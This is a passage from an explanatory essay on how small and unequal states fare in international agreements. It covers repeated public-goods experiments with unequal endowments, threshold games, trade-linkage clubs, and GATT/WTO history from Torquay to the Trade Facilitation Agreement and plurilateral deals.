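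More recently, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2025) studies entry and exit together. In its model, countries start from any given coalition and join or leave one at a time until none wants to move. The paper considers every possible order of moves and divides the gains so that individual countries have reason to accept their share. Its illustration includes both countries that are vulnerable to pollution and countries that aren't. This is closer to real negotiations than a model with ten identical states, but the paper doesn't test it on treaty data.

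### Unequal players in a repeated game

In the basic coalition model, states decide once. When the same parties meet repeatedly, each can make its next contribution depend on what the others did last time. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied whether this sustains cooperation when some players have more to give than others.

In their game, each player receives an endowment of tokens every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by that player's productivity and divide the pot equally. Suppose two players each have 50 tokens and a productivity of 1.6. A player who contributes all 50 gets back only 40 from that contribution, so withholding it gains the player 10 each round. If the partner responds by stopping too, the player loses the 40 that came from the partner's contribution in each later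 round. Full cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 10/40, or 25 per cent.

For n players, let e be a player's endowment, r the player's productivity and δ the chance of another round. Every player i who has an endowment must satisfy:

(δ/n) × (sum of r × e over the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ

Full cooperation can last only if each player stands to lose at least as much when the others stop contributing as it gains by holding back. A player with a large endowment gains more by holding back, and a partner with a small endowment has little to withhold in response. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation becomes impossible once one of them holds 80 per cent of the tokens. Tonga's threat to raise its tariffs fails because Tonga, too, has little to withhold.

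Adding a third player can change this. Suppose two players have 48 tokens each and a third has 4. The third still can't deter anyone, but the first two can deter each other, and full cooperation is possible if the chance of another round is at least about 81 per cent. An agreement can therefore hold despite having a weak member, as long as its strong members have enough leverage over one another.

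A player with no endowment has nothing to withhold, so the condition for cooperation doesn't apply to them, but they still take a share of the pot. Adding one such player to the original pair with 50 tokens each raises the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation from 25 to 87.5 per cent. Adding a second makes cooperation fail, because each contributor would put in 50 tokens and get back 40. In the coalition model, the 90 extra states did no damage because their benefit didn't reduce anyone else's. Members with little to give therefore make cooperation harder to sustain when the agreement supplies something like a shared fund, but do little harm when it supplies something like a stable climate.

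Hauser and colleagues tested the two-player game online with 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50 per cent chance of another round after that. The researchers assigned the 218 pairs at random to five treatments, and 203 pairs finished. The last column below applies the condition above to each treatment. "Surplus" is the players' earnings beyond their endowments, as a percentage of those endowments.

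| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share contributed | Surplus | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% | 25% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% | 75% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% | 37% |
| Aligned | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% | 23% |
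| Misaligned | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% | Impossible |

Contributions were low in the two treatments where a 50 per cent chance of another round was too low to meet the condition. Inequality alone did not ruin cooperation. Groups produced the most when the player with more tokens was also the more productive one, because that player had less to gain from holding back and more of the contributed tokens came from the more productive player.

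In the misaligned treatment, the poor but productive player contributed 62.9 per cent of their tokens and earned 43.5 a round, while the rich partner contributed 39.7 per cent and earned 79.5. Hauser and colleagues counted a decision as reciprocal if a player gave at least as large a fraction as their partner had in the previous round. Poor players reciprocated in 85.9 per cent of rounds and rich players in 44.9 per cent.

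Some rich players used a different standard of fairness. In 12.4 per cent of rounds both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. This resembles reciprocity in tariff talks. If a strong party gives only as much as the weak party can match, much of the strong party's capacity goes unused. If both give the same fraction of what they have, the strong party contributes more, but it has to accept giving more than it receives.

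The design isolates the effect of unequal leverage well, since chance decided who was rich and the players had no history together. It can't show whether governments would respond similarly. Players earned an average bonus of $1.70 on top of a $1 fee, while governments can risk an industry or an election. Players also couldn't leave the group and keep receiving its benefits. Fifteen pairs broke up because someone quit, though the researchers found no link between quitting and how well the pair had cooperated.

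Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the experiment in person with 550 students at Beijing Normal University. Participants again contributed about 70 per cent in the fully equal, unequal-productivity and aligned treatments. The misaligned treatment again had the lowest contributions, at about 55 per cent, and the aligned treatment had the largest surplus. Both players gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds when inequality was aligned and in 18.3 per cent when it was misaligned.

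Another 312 students played in groups of four, with two players of each type. Aligned groups still produced the largest surplus, but their contributions were now similar to those of misaligned groups. Much of their remaining advantage presumably came from the more productive players having more tokens. This is a good replication with a different population and setting, but groups of four are still far smaller than a conference of states.

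Students in the two-player games also played twice, once in each role with a new partner, whereas most states never experience the other role. Wang and colleagues told the students about the swap only after the first session, so it can't have influenced their first set of choices.

### When a group must reach a threshold

The results change if contributions bring no reward until they reach a certain total. Wang and colleagues tested this with 554 students. In the version with unequal endowments and equal productivity, one player had 36 tokens and the other had 12. If the pair contributed a total of 24, each received 20.

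If each gives 12 tokens, the poor player gives their whole endowment, and both end the round 8 tokens better off than if they had kept their endowments and received no reward. If each gives half their endowment, the rich player contributes 18 and gains 2, while the poor player contributes 6 and gains 14. Both arrangements reach the target, and neither player wants to cut their contribution once they have settled on one, so the difficulty is choosing between them.

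Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, whether or not the richer player was the more productive. They did particularly badly in the first few rounds, when many gave too little or more than they needed to. In groups of four, the difficulty lasted throughout the game. Wang and colleagues found that a player's contribution had little relation to what the partner had just given, and sometimes moved the opposite way. That makes sense when a player can give less after a partner gives more and still reach the target.

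Wang and colleagues collected new data for the aligned and misaligned threshold treatments but took the other three treatments from their own earlier experiment. Part of the gap between the aligned and fully equal groups could therefore come from differences between the two sets of students. But the earlier data alone show the effect of unequal endowments when productivity is equal, so the main finding doesn't depend entirely on this comparison.

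In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave group members unequal amounts of money and a fixed target to reach through successive contributions. If a group missed the target, its members faced a 50 per cent chance of losing everything they had left.

Inequality made success less likely even though everyone faced this threat. Communication raised success "dramatically". In the groups that succeeded, rich players signalled early that they would take on more of the burden, and members tended to end up with more equal amounts. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early redistribution from richer to poorer nations could help to avoid a climate disaster.

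For an agreement with many weak members, this suggests settling who pays before asking for contributions. But a rich player in the laboratory who offers to give more is spending their own money and can do it in the next round, while a negotiator speaks for a government that may need its parliament's approval and may lose the next election. Other states know this, so they probably trust an early signal from a rich country less than participants trust one from a rich player. Everyone in the experiment also faced the same 50 per cent risk of loss if the group missed a known target, whereas governments often dispute where a threshold lies and who would suffer from crossing it.

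### Using trade to make states contribute

If trade agreements hold together more easily than agreements on public goods, states could try linking the two. Members would trade freely with each other, contribute to the public good and put tariffs on countries that don't contribute. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" along these lines in 2015. His analysis assumes that outsiders have agreed not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would keep such a promise.

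They show that if outsiders can retaliate, linkage either achieves nothing or depends on how many others join. In an example with eleven countries and the experiment's cost of 5 and benefit of 2, each country that contributes loses 3. The example assumes that free trade with one partner is worth 1 more than trade under mutual tariffs, which is an invented figure, and that countries outside the club trade freely with each other.

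If seven of the other ten countries have joined, an eleventh that joins gains free trade with seven partners and loses it with three. The net trade gain of 4 exceeds the public good's cost of 3, so the country joins. If only six have joined, the net trade gain is 2 and the country stays out. The outcome is therefore stable if all eleven countries join or if none do. A country that joins before enough others have done so faces tariffs and also pays for the public good.

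Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem in the laboratory by having groups vote on linkage. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote in favour put the whole group into the linked game. Under the multilateral rule, linkage took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. They also varied the gains from cooperating on trade relative to those from cooperating on the public good.

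Groups tried linkage more often under the unilateral rule than under the multilateral rule, but were less likely to coordinate successfully when they did. The multilateral groups did better overall, especially when the gains from trade were relatively low. In the published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) stress that the multilateral rule also commits players to the agreement. Most treaties are less binding because governments can leave them.

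The experiment is useful evidence on how to bring a linked agreement into force. It is weaker evidence about unequal states, because the theory behind it assumes identical countries with equally valuable markets. The players also had no armies, loans or alliances to use as pressure outside the game.

A club of large economies could easily pressure Tonga into joining, but Tonga has little to contribute. A large economy would decide whether to join based on how much of its trade the club covers, and 90 members like Tonga would hardly change that. If the agreement took effect once a given number of states had joined, small members could bring it into force before the large economies had any reason to take part. It would be safer to require that members account for a minimum share of world trade before the agreement takes effect.

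## What negotiating records show about who bargained and who received concessions

Unlike players in a laboratory game, whose partners are assigned by researchers, tariff negotiators choose their partners and the goods they will discuss, so a state can receive no concessions because no other state wanted to discuss its exports. Governments' papers and tariff schedules are the best evidence of what negotiators chose and what resulted.

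### How negotiators bargained at Torquay

The declassified Torquay records contain the requests, offers and counteroffers that 38 countries exchanged on individual products. Bagwell and colleagues analysed the records from the American negotiations.

Governments haggled less than one might expect. They mostly made take-it-or-leave-it offers on the size of a tariff cut and bargained over which products to include. They also changed their own lists of offers rather than proposing changes to a partner's. Suppose the United States offered Norway a package that included a cut on tinned fish, and Norway thought the whole package too small. Norway would withdraw one of its own offers, such as a cut on American tractors, and wait, rather than ask for a deeper cut on fish. Some first offers stayed unchanged for long periods, until the two sides made a single change and settled as other negotiations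 were ending.

This style of bargaining probably favours a country with a long list of offers. A country with only two or three offers that others want can object by withdrawing one only two or three times.

The biggest suppliers of a product dominated the talks about it, and governments seem to have directed their requests even more narrowly than the principal supplier rule required. But smaller suppliers sometimes played a significant part. Governments also made many offers that the recipient had not requested, and a few that no country had requested, so a small exporter could receive a concession without asking for it. Since these records cover only negotiations involving the United States, they can't show how two small countries dealt with each other.

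As the terms-of-trade theory implies, the United States was more likely to offer tariff cuts on goods where its purchases had more influence on the world price, and those offers were more likely to remain at the end of the round. This is discouraging for a country like Tonga, whose purchases don't influence the world price of any good.

In the 2020 published version of the study, Bagwell and colleagues conclude that governments showed little strategic behaviour at Torquay. They suggest that the MFN rule and the practice of balancing concessions across all partners could explain why.

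### Whether free riders held the talks back

The risk of free riding is greater when many countries export a product than when one country supplies most of it. Suppose a tariff cut is worth $100 million a year to foreign exporters. If one country sells 80 per cent of the product, it gains $80 million and will make a large concession to get the cut. If ten countries sell 10 per cent each, none of them will offer concessions worth more than $10 million, and each will hope that another country makes the concessions instead.

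Tariffs should therefore be lower on products with a few dominant exporters. Bown reports in *The WTO and GATT* that the economists Rodney Ludema and Anna Maria Mayda found less free riding and lower tariffs in US data where exporters were more concentrated. They see this as a justification for the principal supplier rule.

A small exporter's prospects therefore depend partly on who else sells the same good. A large exporter of that good may negotiate a lower duty for everyone. If there are only small sellers, say twenty of them, there may be no negotiation over the duty unless they make a joint offer, as the GATT secretariat suggested in 1961.

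At Torquay, however, Bagwell and colleagues found no evidence that free riding was a major problem for the United States, after accounting for how concentrated each product's exporters were and how much of the product came from countries that weren't at the conference. They consider this consistent with their theory that reciprocal cuts leave a free rider with nothing to gain. The two findings may be compatible, since Ludema and Mayda studied tariffs, while Bagwell and colleagues studied offers in a single round. But they leave it uncertain how much free riding matters in practice.

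### The Uruguay Round with and without the MFN rule

Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, simulated a much later round, the Uruguay Round. They used 1990 trade flows to estimate how much bargaining power each country must have had to produce the round's tariff cuts. In their model, every pair of countries bargains at the same time and treats the other pairs' deals as given. They then removed the MFN rule and ran the negotiations again.

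With the rule, every country gained, including some that did not bargain. World real income rose by roughly 0.07 per cent, about a fifth of the 0.34 per cent that the best possible tariffs would have added. Without the rule, tariffs fell further, but world income was 0.02 per cent lower than in 1990.

Deeper tariff cuts can make the world poorer if they apply only to favoured partners. Each deal takes sales from countries outside it, and buyers switch to a favoured supplier even when another could make the good more cheaply. Each deal seems to benefit both partners when considered on its own, but the combined damage from everyone else's deals is greater than the gains. Dropping the rule against such deals would help the strongest countries most and hurt the weakest most.

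Outsiders free-ride in this simulation, whereas they gained nothing in the three-country model. This is probably because the simulated governments don't have to balance their concessions. They must follow the MFN rule, negotiate with the principal supplier and keep their existing bindings, but one side can still give more than it gets. If real bargains are similarly uneven, a state with little to trade gains something from them, but probably not much, since the total gain in the simulation was small.

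The simulation reveals little about the smallest states, because it covers six countries individually and combines the rest of the world into five regions. A region can gain while one of its members loses. The model also assumes that governments try to maximise national income, so it leaves out lobbying.

### The nine developing countries that bargained in the Kennedy Round

When J. Michael Finger argued in 1979 for developing countries to make offers, he cited the Kennedy Round of 1964–67 as strong evidence that "reciprocity pays". His comparison, which Bagwell and Staiger quote, is between the nine developing countries that bargained actively and the other developing countries. The United States made concessions on $571 million of its imports from the nine, or 33 per cent of what it had bought from them in 1964. It made concessions on about $300 million of its imports from the others, or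 only 5 per cent of the roughly $6 billion it bought from them.

Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, the nine could not have won a lower duty than other members on the same good, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent must come mainly from differences in what the two groups sold.

Finger's explanation is that the nine asked for cuts on their own exports and offered concessions in return. But the nine may instead have joined the negotiations because they already sold goods that the United States was willing to discuss. If much of the $6 billion consisted of raw materials that entered duty-free, those goods had no duty to cut. Other goods were not open to negotiation. *The WTO and GATT* describes how governments exempted most farm trade from GATT rules from the 1950s, and how a separate arrangement restricted trade in cotton textiles from 1962. A country that mainly sold cotton shirts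 would have gained little in the Kennedy Round however hard it bargained.

Bagwell and Staiger mention some indirect support for Finger. When rich countries later lowered tariffs for developing countries without asking for cuts in return, they tended to exclude politically sensitive goods such as footwear and some clothing and farm products. But rich countries also protected these goods in rounds where they did bargain, so the exclusions may only reflect how hard it is for any government to open those markets.

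A better test would compare how often the United States cut duties on similar products when a main supplier took part in the negotiations and when none did. Finger's totals don't allow that comparison. Bargaining probably explains part of the 28-percentage-point gap, because negotiators concentrated on goods that a participant wanted to sell, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to it.

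### When developing countries bargained with each other

If rich countries' indifference were the only problem, small developing countries should do better when they negotiate with each other. *The most-favored nation rule in principle and practice* (Gowa and Hicks, 2012) examines two agreements among developing countries, the Protocol Relating to Trade Negotiations and the Global System of Trade Preferences. The participants accounted for about 80 per cent of the output of all developing countries in the GATT.

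The tariff cuts and the growth in trade went disproportionately to a few of the largest members, just as they did in the GATT as a whole. This makes sense if market size matters most, since a large developing country has no more reason than a rich one to offer concessions for access to a tiny market. Gowa and Hicks argue that the MFN clause itself encourages this pattern. A government that must extend each cut to everyone will try to limit how much it concedes, and it can do so by cutting tariffs on goods that its main partners sell. The resulting tariff is formally the same for all members but mostly benefits the largest.

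Because large members trade more, they would receive most of the benefit even if the cuts favored no one. The finding is therefore more troubling if the largest members' share of the cuts exceeded their share of the trade.

### Measuring who gave more

A small tariff cut by a large importer can matter more to exporters than a large cut by a small importer, so tariff rates alone don't show who gave more. *The Balance of Concessions in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar, Chang and Song, 2025) measures concessions by their effect on the terms of trade for 38 economies from 1995 to 2018.

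They take each pair of economies in turn and simulate a trade war between those two alone, with all other tariffs in the world unchanged. Each side charges the tariffs that suit it best, given what the other charges. These can't exceed 100 per cent or, in most cases, fall below the highest rate that the country actually charges on that type of good. Beshkar and colleagues then calculate how much each side gains or loses through its terms of trade when the two return to their actual tariffs. If T is that gain in dollars, the net concession that country h gives country f is:

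½ × (T_f − T_h)

If returning to normal tariffs costs country h $4 billion and brings country f $10 billion, the net concession is half of 10 − (−4), or $7 billion. This is how much more f gets than the $3 billion each country would receive from an equal split of their $6 billion joint gain. That joint gain comes at the expense of third countries, because the two now buy more from each other and less from everyone else.

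Adding up an economy's net concessions to all its partners gives its overall balance. These were the largest balances in 2018:

| Net givers | $ billion | Net receivers | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 73.4 | South Korea | 36.2 |
| European Union | 19.9 | Japan | 21.3 |
| India | 12.7 | Taiwan | 20.1 |
| China | 12.6 | Switzerland | 10.0 |
| Indonesia | 3.2 | Singapore | 9.9 |

The United States gave the most by a wide margin, and more than the roughly $47 billion it spent on foreign aid that year. But South Korea received more from China ($22.2 billion) than from the United States ($3.6 billion).

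American net concessions were about $24 billion in 1996 and tripled over the next 22 years. The American economy grew from about $8 trillion to over $20 trillion in the same period, so the concessions rose only from about 0.30 to 0.36 per cent of national output.

Beshkar and colleagues attribute much of America's $73 billion in net concessions in 2018 to trade imbalances. A country with a trade deficit spends more than it earns, which makes it a more important customer. Its tariffs would therefore push foreign prices down further, so it gives up more by keeping them low. When they simulated a world in which every country's trade balanced, American net concessions in 2018 fell to $33 billion, while China's rose from about $13 billion to $24 billion. American trade was roughly balanced in the early 1990s, so the negotiators of the Uruguay Round probably didn't expect the later imbalances or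 their effect on concessions.

Unequal tariff rates mattered much less. In 2015, the United States charged an average tariff of less than 3 per cent, while its exporters faced nearly 7 per cent. But if it had charged its partners the rates they charged it, its net concessions would have been only 1 to 10 per cent lower, depending on the year.

The finding that the United States gave more than it received seems fairly robust, but the exact amounts do not. When Beshkar and colleagues assumed that both sides in every trade war would charge tariffs of 50 per cent, the United States was still a large net giver, while China and the European Union became net receivers. When they accounted for services and for imported parts used in other products, they found that ignoring the parts had roughly doubled the estimate of American concessions to Mexico. The model also requires estimates of how strongly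 trade responds to tariffs. In 13 of the 22 goods sectors, their estimates had the wrong sign, implying that higher tariffs increased trade, so they had to substitute other figures. They also warn that the tariff data may contain substantial errors.

The sample includes a few small economies, such as Brunei, Iceland and Laos, but South Africa is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa, and no island states from the Pacific or the Caribbean are included. Beshkar and colleagues put roughly 100 WTO members in a "rest of the world" group and don't report its balance, so their study can't show whether Tonga, for example, has received more than it gave.

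The estimates include Hong Kong and Singapore, which have no tariffs left to cut. Singapore was a net receiver of $9.9 billion, while Hong Kong was a net giver of about $0.6 billion. An economy with nothing left to offer can evidently still benefit when others keep their tariffs low. Singapore may have done even better than its figure suggests. The method counts its zero tariffs as a concession because it assumes Singapore would charge about 11 per cent on average in a trade war, but Singapore keeps them at zero by choice.

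### Whether the United States gave more than it got

The balance of concessions became a political issue in April 2025, when President Trump imposed "reciprocal" tariffs and blamed American trade deficits largely on other countries' lack of reciprocity. Grossman and Sykes (2026) dispute that explanation in *An economic perspective on the 'reciprocal tariffs'*.

During GATT rounds, the US State Department judged reciprocity by whether total American exports could be expected to rise by about as much as total imports. Reciprocity never meant equal tariffs on each product or balanced trade with each partner. A trade deficit with one partner is not evidence of unfairness. Most people similarly run a deficit with their grocer and a surplus with their employer.

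Grossman and Sykes also find little difference between American tariffs and those of other rich economies. In 2024, the average rate was 3.4 per cent in the United States, 2.4 per cent in Australia, 3.9 per cent in Japan and 5.1 per cent in the European Union. And the United States has some high barriers, including a 25 per cent tariff on light trucks that dates from the 1960s.

This is compatible with much of what Beshkar and colleagues found. Grossman and Sykes focus mainly on what negotiators expected when they made their bargains, and a bargain that was fair when governments signed it can be lopsided twenty years later. Neither they nor Beshkar and colleagues treat tariffs as the main cause of the American trade deficit, which Grossman and Sykes attribute largely to the gap between national saving and investment. Beshkar and colleagues show that the deficit made existing tariff commitments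 more burdensome for the United States. In his order, the president instead claimed that unequal treatment had caused the deficit.

The $33 billion that remains when trade balances is harder to reconcile with a fair exchange of tariff cuts. Beshkar and colleagues suggest that American governments may have accepted an uneven deal on tariffs in return for concessions in other policy areas or for geopolitical reasons. *Grossman and Sykes on Reciprocity in U.S. Trade Relations*, a blog post from October 2025, supports this explanation. American negotiators often pushed for rules on intellectual property, labour and foreign investment, and it is hard to say how much a Mexican promise on labour rights is worth in steel tariffs. The post also discusses anti-dumping duties, which a comparison of ordinary tariffs leaves out. Governments add these duties to the ordinary tariff on goods they consider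 unfairly cheap. The United States uses them heavily, and its duties on mattresses from Slovenia reached 744.81 per cent.

Grossman and Sykes accept part of the complaint. Average tariffs are 17 per cent in India and 11.2 per cent in Brazil, partly because negotiators asked developing countries for little when their markets were unimportant. Some of those markets have since become large, and their governments may now look like free riders on earlier tariff cuts. But the United States supported the lenient treatment, and it has run a goods trade surplus with Brazil every year since 2007.

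Later rounds didn't remove this difference, because reciprocity requires members to balance their new concessions but not to equalize the tariffs they started with. A country that made few concessions to join when its market was small can keep its high tariffs as its market grows, unless other members find something to offer in exchange for lowering them.

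## How the trade rules changed as membership grew

The GATT grew from 23 members in 1947 to 128 by the end of 1994, and roughly half of them joined without negotiating any tariffs. Article XXVI:5(c) made this possible. Britain, France and other members had applied the treaty to their colonies. When a colony gained control of its trade policy, the former ruler could sponsor it by declaring that it now had that control, and the new state became a member.

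When Ghana became independent in 1957, it kept the rights it had held as a colony because Britain, its former ruler, could sponsor it for membership. Without sponsorship, it would have had to apply as an outsider, win a two-thirds vote and probably cut tariffs in return for entry. A sponsored member took over any tariff bindings its ruler had negotiated for the territory, but there were often few or none. The existing members gave up little by not asking for more, since most of these markets were small.

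Joining the WTO is much harder now. Ethiopia applied in 2003, and by November 2026 it had signed 11 of the 17 market-access agreements it needs with individual members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia's WTO Bid Has 6 Trade Deals Left* (2026). Other members are also checking its laws against WTO rules. Its trade minister called membership an "international, legally binding anchor" for reforms, the benefit that the commitment theory predicts for a small country.

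### Excusing developing members from reciprocity

The former colonies wanted better access to rich markets but had little to offer in return. In 1964, developing countries formed a bloc of 77 at the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development and pressed for different trade rules. GATT members responded in 1965 by agreeing to add a part on development to the treaty. In Article XXXVI:8, the developed members declare that they "do not expect reciprocity for commitments made by them in trade negotiations" to lower barriers to developing countries' trade. A note explains that developing members should not have to make contributions that conflict with their own development, financial and trade needs.

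This clause excuses poor countries from offering concessions in return for tariff cuts, but it gives rich countries no new reason to cut tariffs. If a country that exports shirts offers nothing in return for a lower duty on them, exporters in the rich country have no reason to lobby against the domestic shirtmakers. Developing countries could still make offers under the clause, as nine did in the Kennedy Round.

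Developing countries also wanted rich countries to charge them tariffs below the MFN rate, which Article I forbade. In 1971, GATT members waived the rule for ten years to allow this, and the Enabling Clause of 1979 made the permission permanent. The clause also lets developing countries exchange tariff cuts among themselves without extending them to all members. It allows even better terms for the least developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations identifies by income and other criteria.

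Under the Enabling Clause, an importer that normally charges a 12 per cent tariff on shirts can admit them duty-free from developing countries. Exporters in those countries then have an advantage over rich competitors that no MFN cut could give them. Developing countries receive this preference without making concessions in return, but the importer chooses which products to include and can withdraw it later without compensation, because it isn't a binding commitment.

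The 1979 decision also stated an expectation that developing members would take on more obligations as their economies improved, but it set no test for when. Neither the GATT nor the WTO has defined "developing country", so members classify themselves.

### From optional codes to a single package

By the 1970s, tariffs had fallen far enough that many exporters worried more about subsidies, product standards and customs procedures. Adding rules on these subjects to the GATT would have required at least two-thirds of the members to accept an amendment, and many developing countries didn't want new obligations. In the Tokyo Round of 1973–79, the large traders instead wrote nine separate agreements, usually called codes, which bound only the governments that signed them. Most developing countries stayed out of most of the codes.

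Making the codes optional let willing governments go ahead, but members ended up with different obligations to each other. For example, the subsidies code allowed an importing country to put an extra duty on subsidised goods only if they injured its own industry. The United States refused to apply this injury test to many countries that hadn't signed. But GATT members had declared in 1979 that the codes didn't affect the existing rights of non-signatories, including their most-favoured-nation (MFN) rights, so both the United States and the non-signatories could claim to be following the rules.

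In the Uruguay Round (1986–94), governments instead negotiated a single undertaking, under which every member had to accept every agreement apart from a few in an annex. Nothing in the GATT allowed a majority to impose this on a reluctant member, so the United States and the European Community put pressure on other members by joining the new WTO, which had its own legally separate version of the GATT, and withdrawing from the 1947 treaty. A country that refused the package would have kept its rights only against other countries that remained in the 1947 treaty, and would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

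A single package also made it easier to link issues, so a developing country could offer something else if others did not want its tariff cuts. Rich countries mainly wanted rules on intellectual property and services, while many developing countries wanted changes in textiles and agriculture.

### Whether developing members gave more than they got

The intellectual property agreement requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years from the date of application. Most developing members had until 2000 to comply, and those that had excluded products such as medicines from patents could wait until 2005. Least-developed countries have had several extensions, the latest until 2034. The services agreement required less, because each member lists the sectors it will open and can keep that list short.

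In return, rich importers agreed to remove their quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years. They had to bring 16 per cent of their imports of these goods under normal GATT rules in 1995, another 17 per cent in 1998 and 18 per cent in 2002. They could leave the remaining 49 per cent until 1 January 2005. They also chose which products to include first and could start with goods they had never restricted. Most developing countries therefore had to adopt the patent rules well before they received much of what they had bargained for.

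The agriculture agreement based its limits on farm subsidies on what governments were already spending. Rich countries had to cut their most trade-distorting support by 20 per cent, so one that had been spending $10 billion could still spend $8 billion. A developing country that had spent nothing could not build up a similar programme, because its support, apart from certain exempt schemes, was generally limited to 10 per cent of the value of its farm production.

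Developing countries are still angry about this. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) is a guide to reform proposals written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. It describes how African governments want to correct the imbalance in farm support. The African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group also objects that the rules now prohibit kinds of support that rich countries used while industrialising.

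J. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated in *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* (1999) that complying with the new rules on customs valuation, food safety and intellectual property could cost a country about $150 million, more than a year's development budget in many of the poorest countries. They based the estimate on the costs of development projects in a handful of countries, so it is only a rough guide to costs elsewhere.

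However, every country and region gained from the round's tariff cuts in the simulation by Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, which leaves out patents and compliance costs. The European Union also notes, according to Naidu, that developing countries have doubled their share of world exports since 1995. But China accounts for much of that growth, and the figure can't show how much of it the WTO's rules caused.

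The balance between what countries gave and what they got probably varied. A competitive clothing exporter could gain a lot when the quotas ended, while a less competitive one could lose, because the quotas had also held back its larger rivals. A country with no clothing industry had accepted the patent rules for very little in return. A country seems most likely to have given more than it got if it was poor, exported few of the goods that rich countries agreed to liberalise, and had to pay for new institutions.

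### The Doha Round and the Trade Facilitation Agreement

The WTO takes most decisions by consensus, which exists when no member present formally objects. When members negotiate a round as one package, known as a single undertaking, even the smallest state can offer something others want, its agreement to the whole package. When the Doha Round began in 2001, a member with a negligible market could in principle block a deal worth billions to the large traders, although it might face heavy pressure if it tried.

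Under the Doha plan, developing members would cut their tariffs by less than rich members, and the least developed countries would make no cuts. Ministers came close to agreeing on an outline in July 2008, but the talks broke down, most visibly over how easily developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India wanted a lower import threshold for raising tariffs than the United States would accept. Because the round was a single package, this disagreement also held up subjects on which members were closer to agreement. Other obstacles, such as the latecomers problem, may already have made the package less attractive.

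In 2011, ministers accepted that they might finish parts of the agenda separately. The main result was the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which aims to move goods through customs faster. It lets each developing member sort the agreement's measures into three categories:

- Category A covers measures the member applies as soon as the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is an LDC.
- Category B covers measures it will apply after a delay that it chooses.
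- Category C covers measures for which it needs both a delay and outside help.

A poor member might put the publication of its customs rules in Category A and a new inspection system in Category B. It could put a single electronic system for import paperwork in Category C, to begin once a donor has paid for the computers and trained the staff. If the help doesn't arrive, the member can ask for more time, and a group of experts examines its case. Other members can't bring a dispute against an LDC over a Category B or C measure until eight years after the LDC implements the measure.

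Earlier agreements mostly gave developing countries a fixed number of extra years, whether or not they would be ready by then. This agreement ties a country's obligations to what it can do and to whether it has received help. Donors are in effect making a side payment, though the agreement doesn't oblige any donor to pay a set amount.

The European Union wants to use the same approach more widely. It may not transfer easily, because faster customs clearance benefits the country that introduces it as well as foreign exporters. A government might be able to enforce stricter patents or limit its subsidies but not want to, and technical assistance wouldn't change that. Money is also a problem. The LDC Group complains that aid for trade is falling, and Naidu found in the reform papers no commitment from donors to increase it.

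Even this agreement needed every member's consent. In 2014, India delayed formal adoption until it received assurances about its public food stocks, which had no direct connection to customs. The agreement took effect in 2017, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it.

### Deals that start without everyone

Governments can cut tariffs on a single sector without a consensus of all members. In 1996, 29 governments signed the Information Technology Agreement, promising to remove duties on products such as computers and semiconductors if participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in those products. The signatories accounted for about 83 per cent, so the agreement could not start until more governments joined in 1997.

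Each participant wrote the zero duties into its own schedule and applied them to all members. Nobody needed permission, because a WTO member can lower its own tariffs at any time. Outsiders could free-ride, but if they supplied a tenth of the trade, they would receive only about a tenth of the new sales unless they took business from participants. A large producer that stayed out also risked preventing the deal from starting.

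This arrangement works best when a few economies dominate a sector. Small members that produce no computers don't affect whether the threshold is met, and they can still buy or sell under the lower tariffs. But large traders choose which sectors to negotiate, and they are unlikely to start with the farm products that many poor countries export.

New rules on subjects other than tariffs are harder to fit into schedules. Members can add a plurilateral agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, but only by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement that it doesn't have to join. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), by the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn, reports that this has happened repeatedly to the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which seeks to make foreign investment easier. Its 131 participants, 79 per cent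 of the membership, have proposed adding it to the WTO's rules twelve times, and other members have blocked it every time. India has been the main opponent, and at least once it was the only one.

India argues that investment is outside the WTO's mandate and that members never agreed to start these negotiations. It also regards the WTO as an integrated system in which any departure from common rules needs every member's consent. The founding treaty supports India on the procedure, since it explicitly requires consensus for additions to Annex 4. India also has a practical reason to resist. It wants a permanent right to buy rice and wheat from farmers at supported prices for public stocks, which large farm exporters oppose, as Reuters' *WTO reform talks stall as US-India divide blocks progress in Cameroon* explains. If those exporters could make new rules without India, they would have less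 reason to compromise with it on food.

Supporters answer that a voluntary pact imposes nothing on outsiders. The United States accepts that no member should be bound without its consent, but it believes that willing members must be able to make agreements among themselves. It thinks all 166 members are very unlikely to reach new agreements on substantive subjects. That seems fair given the past decade, although members did agree on fisheries subsidies in 2022.

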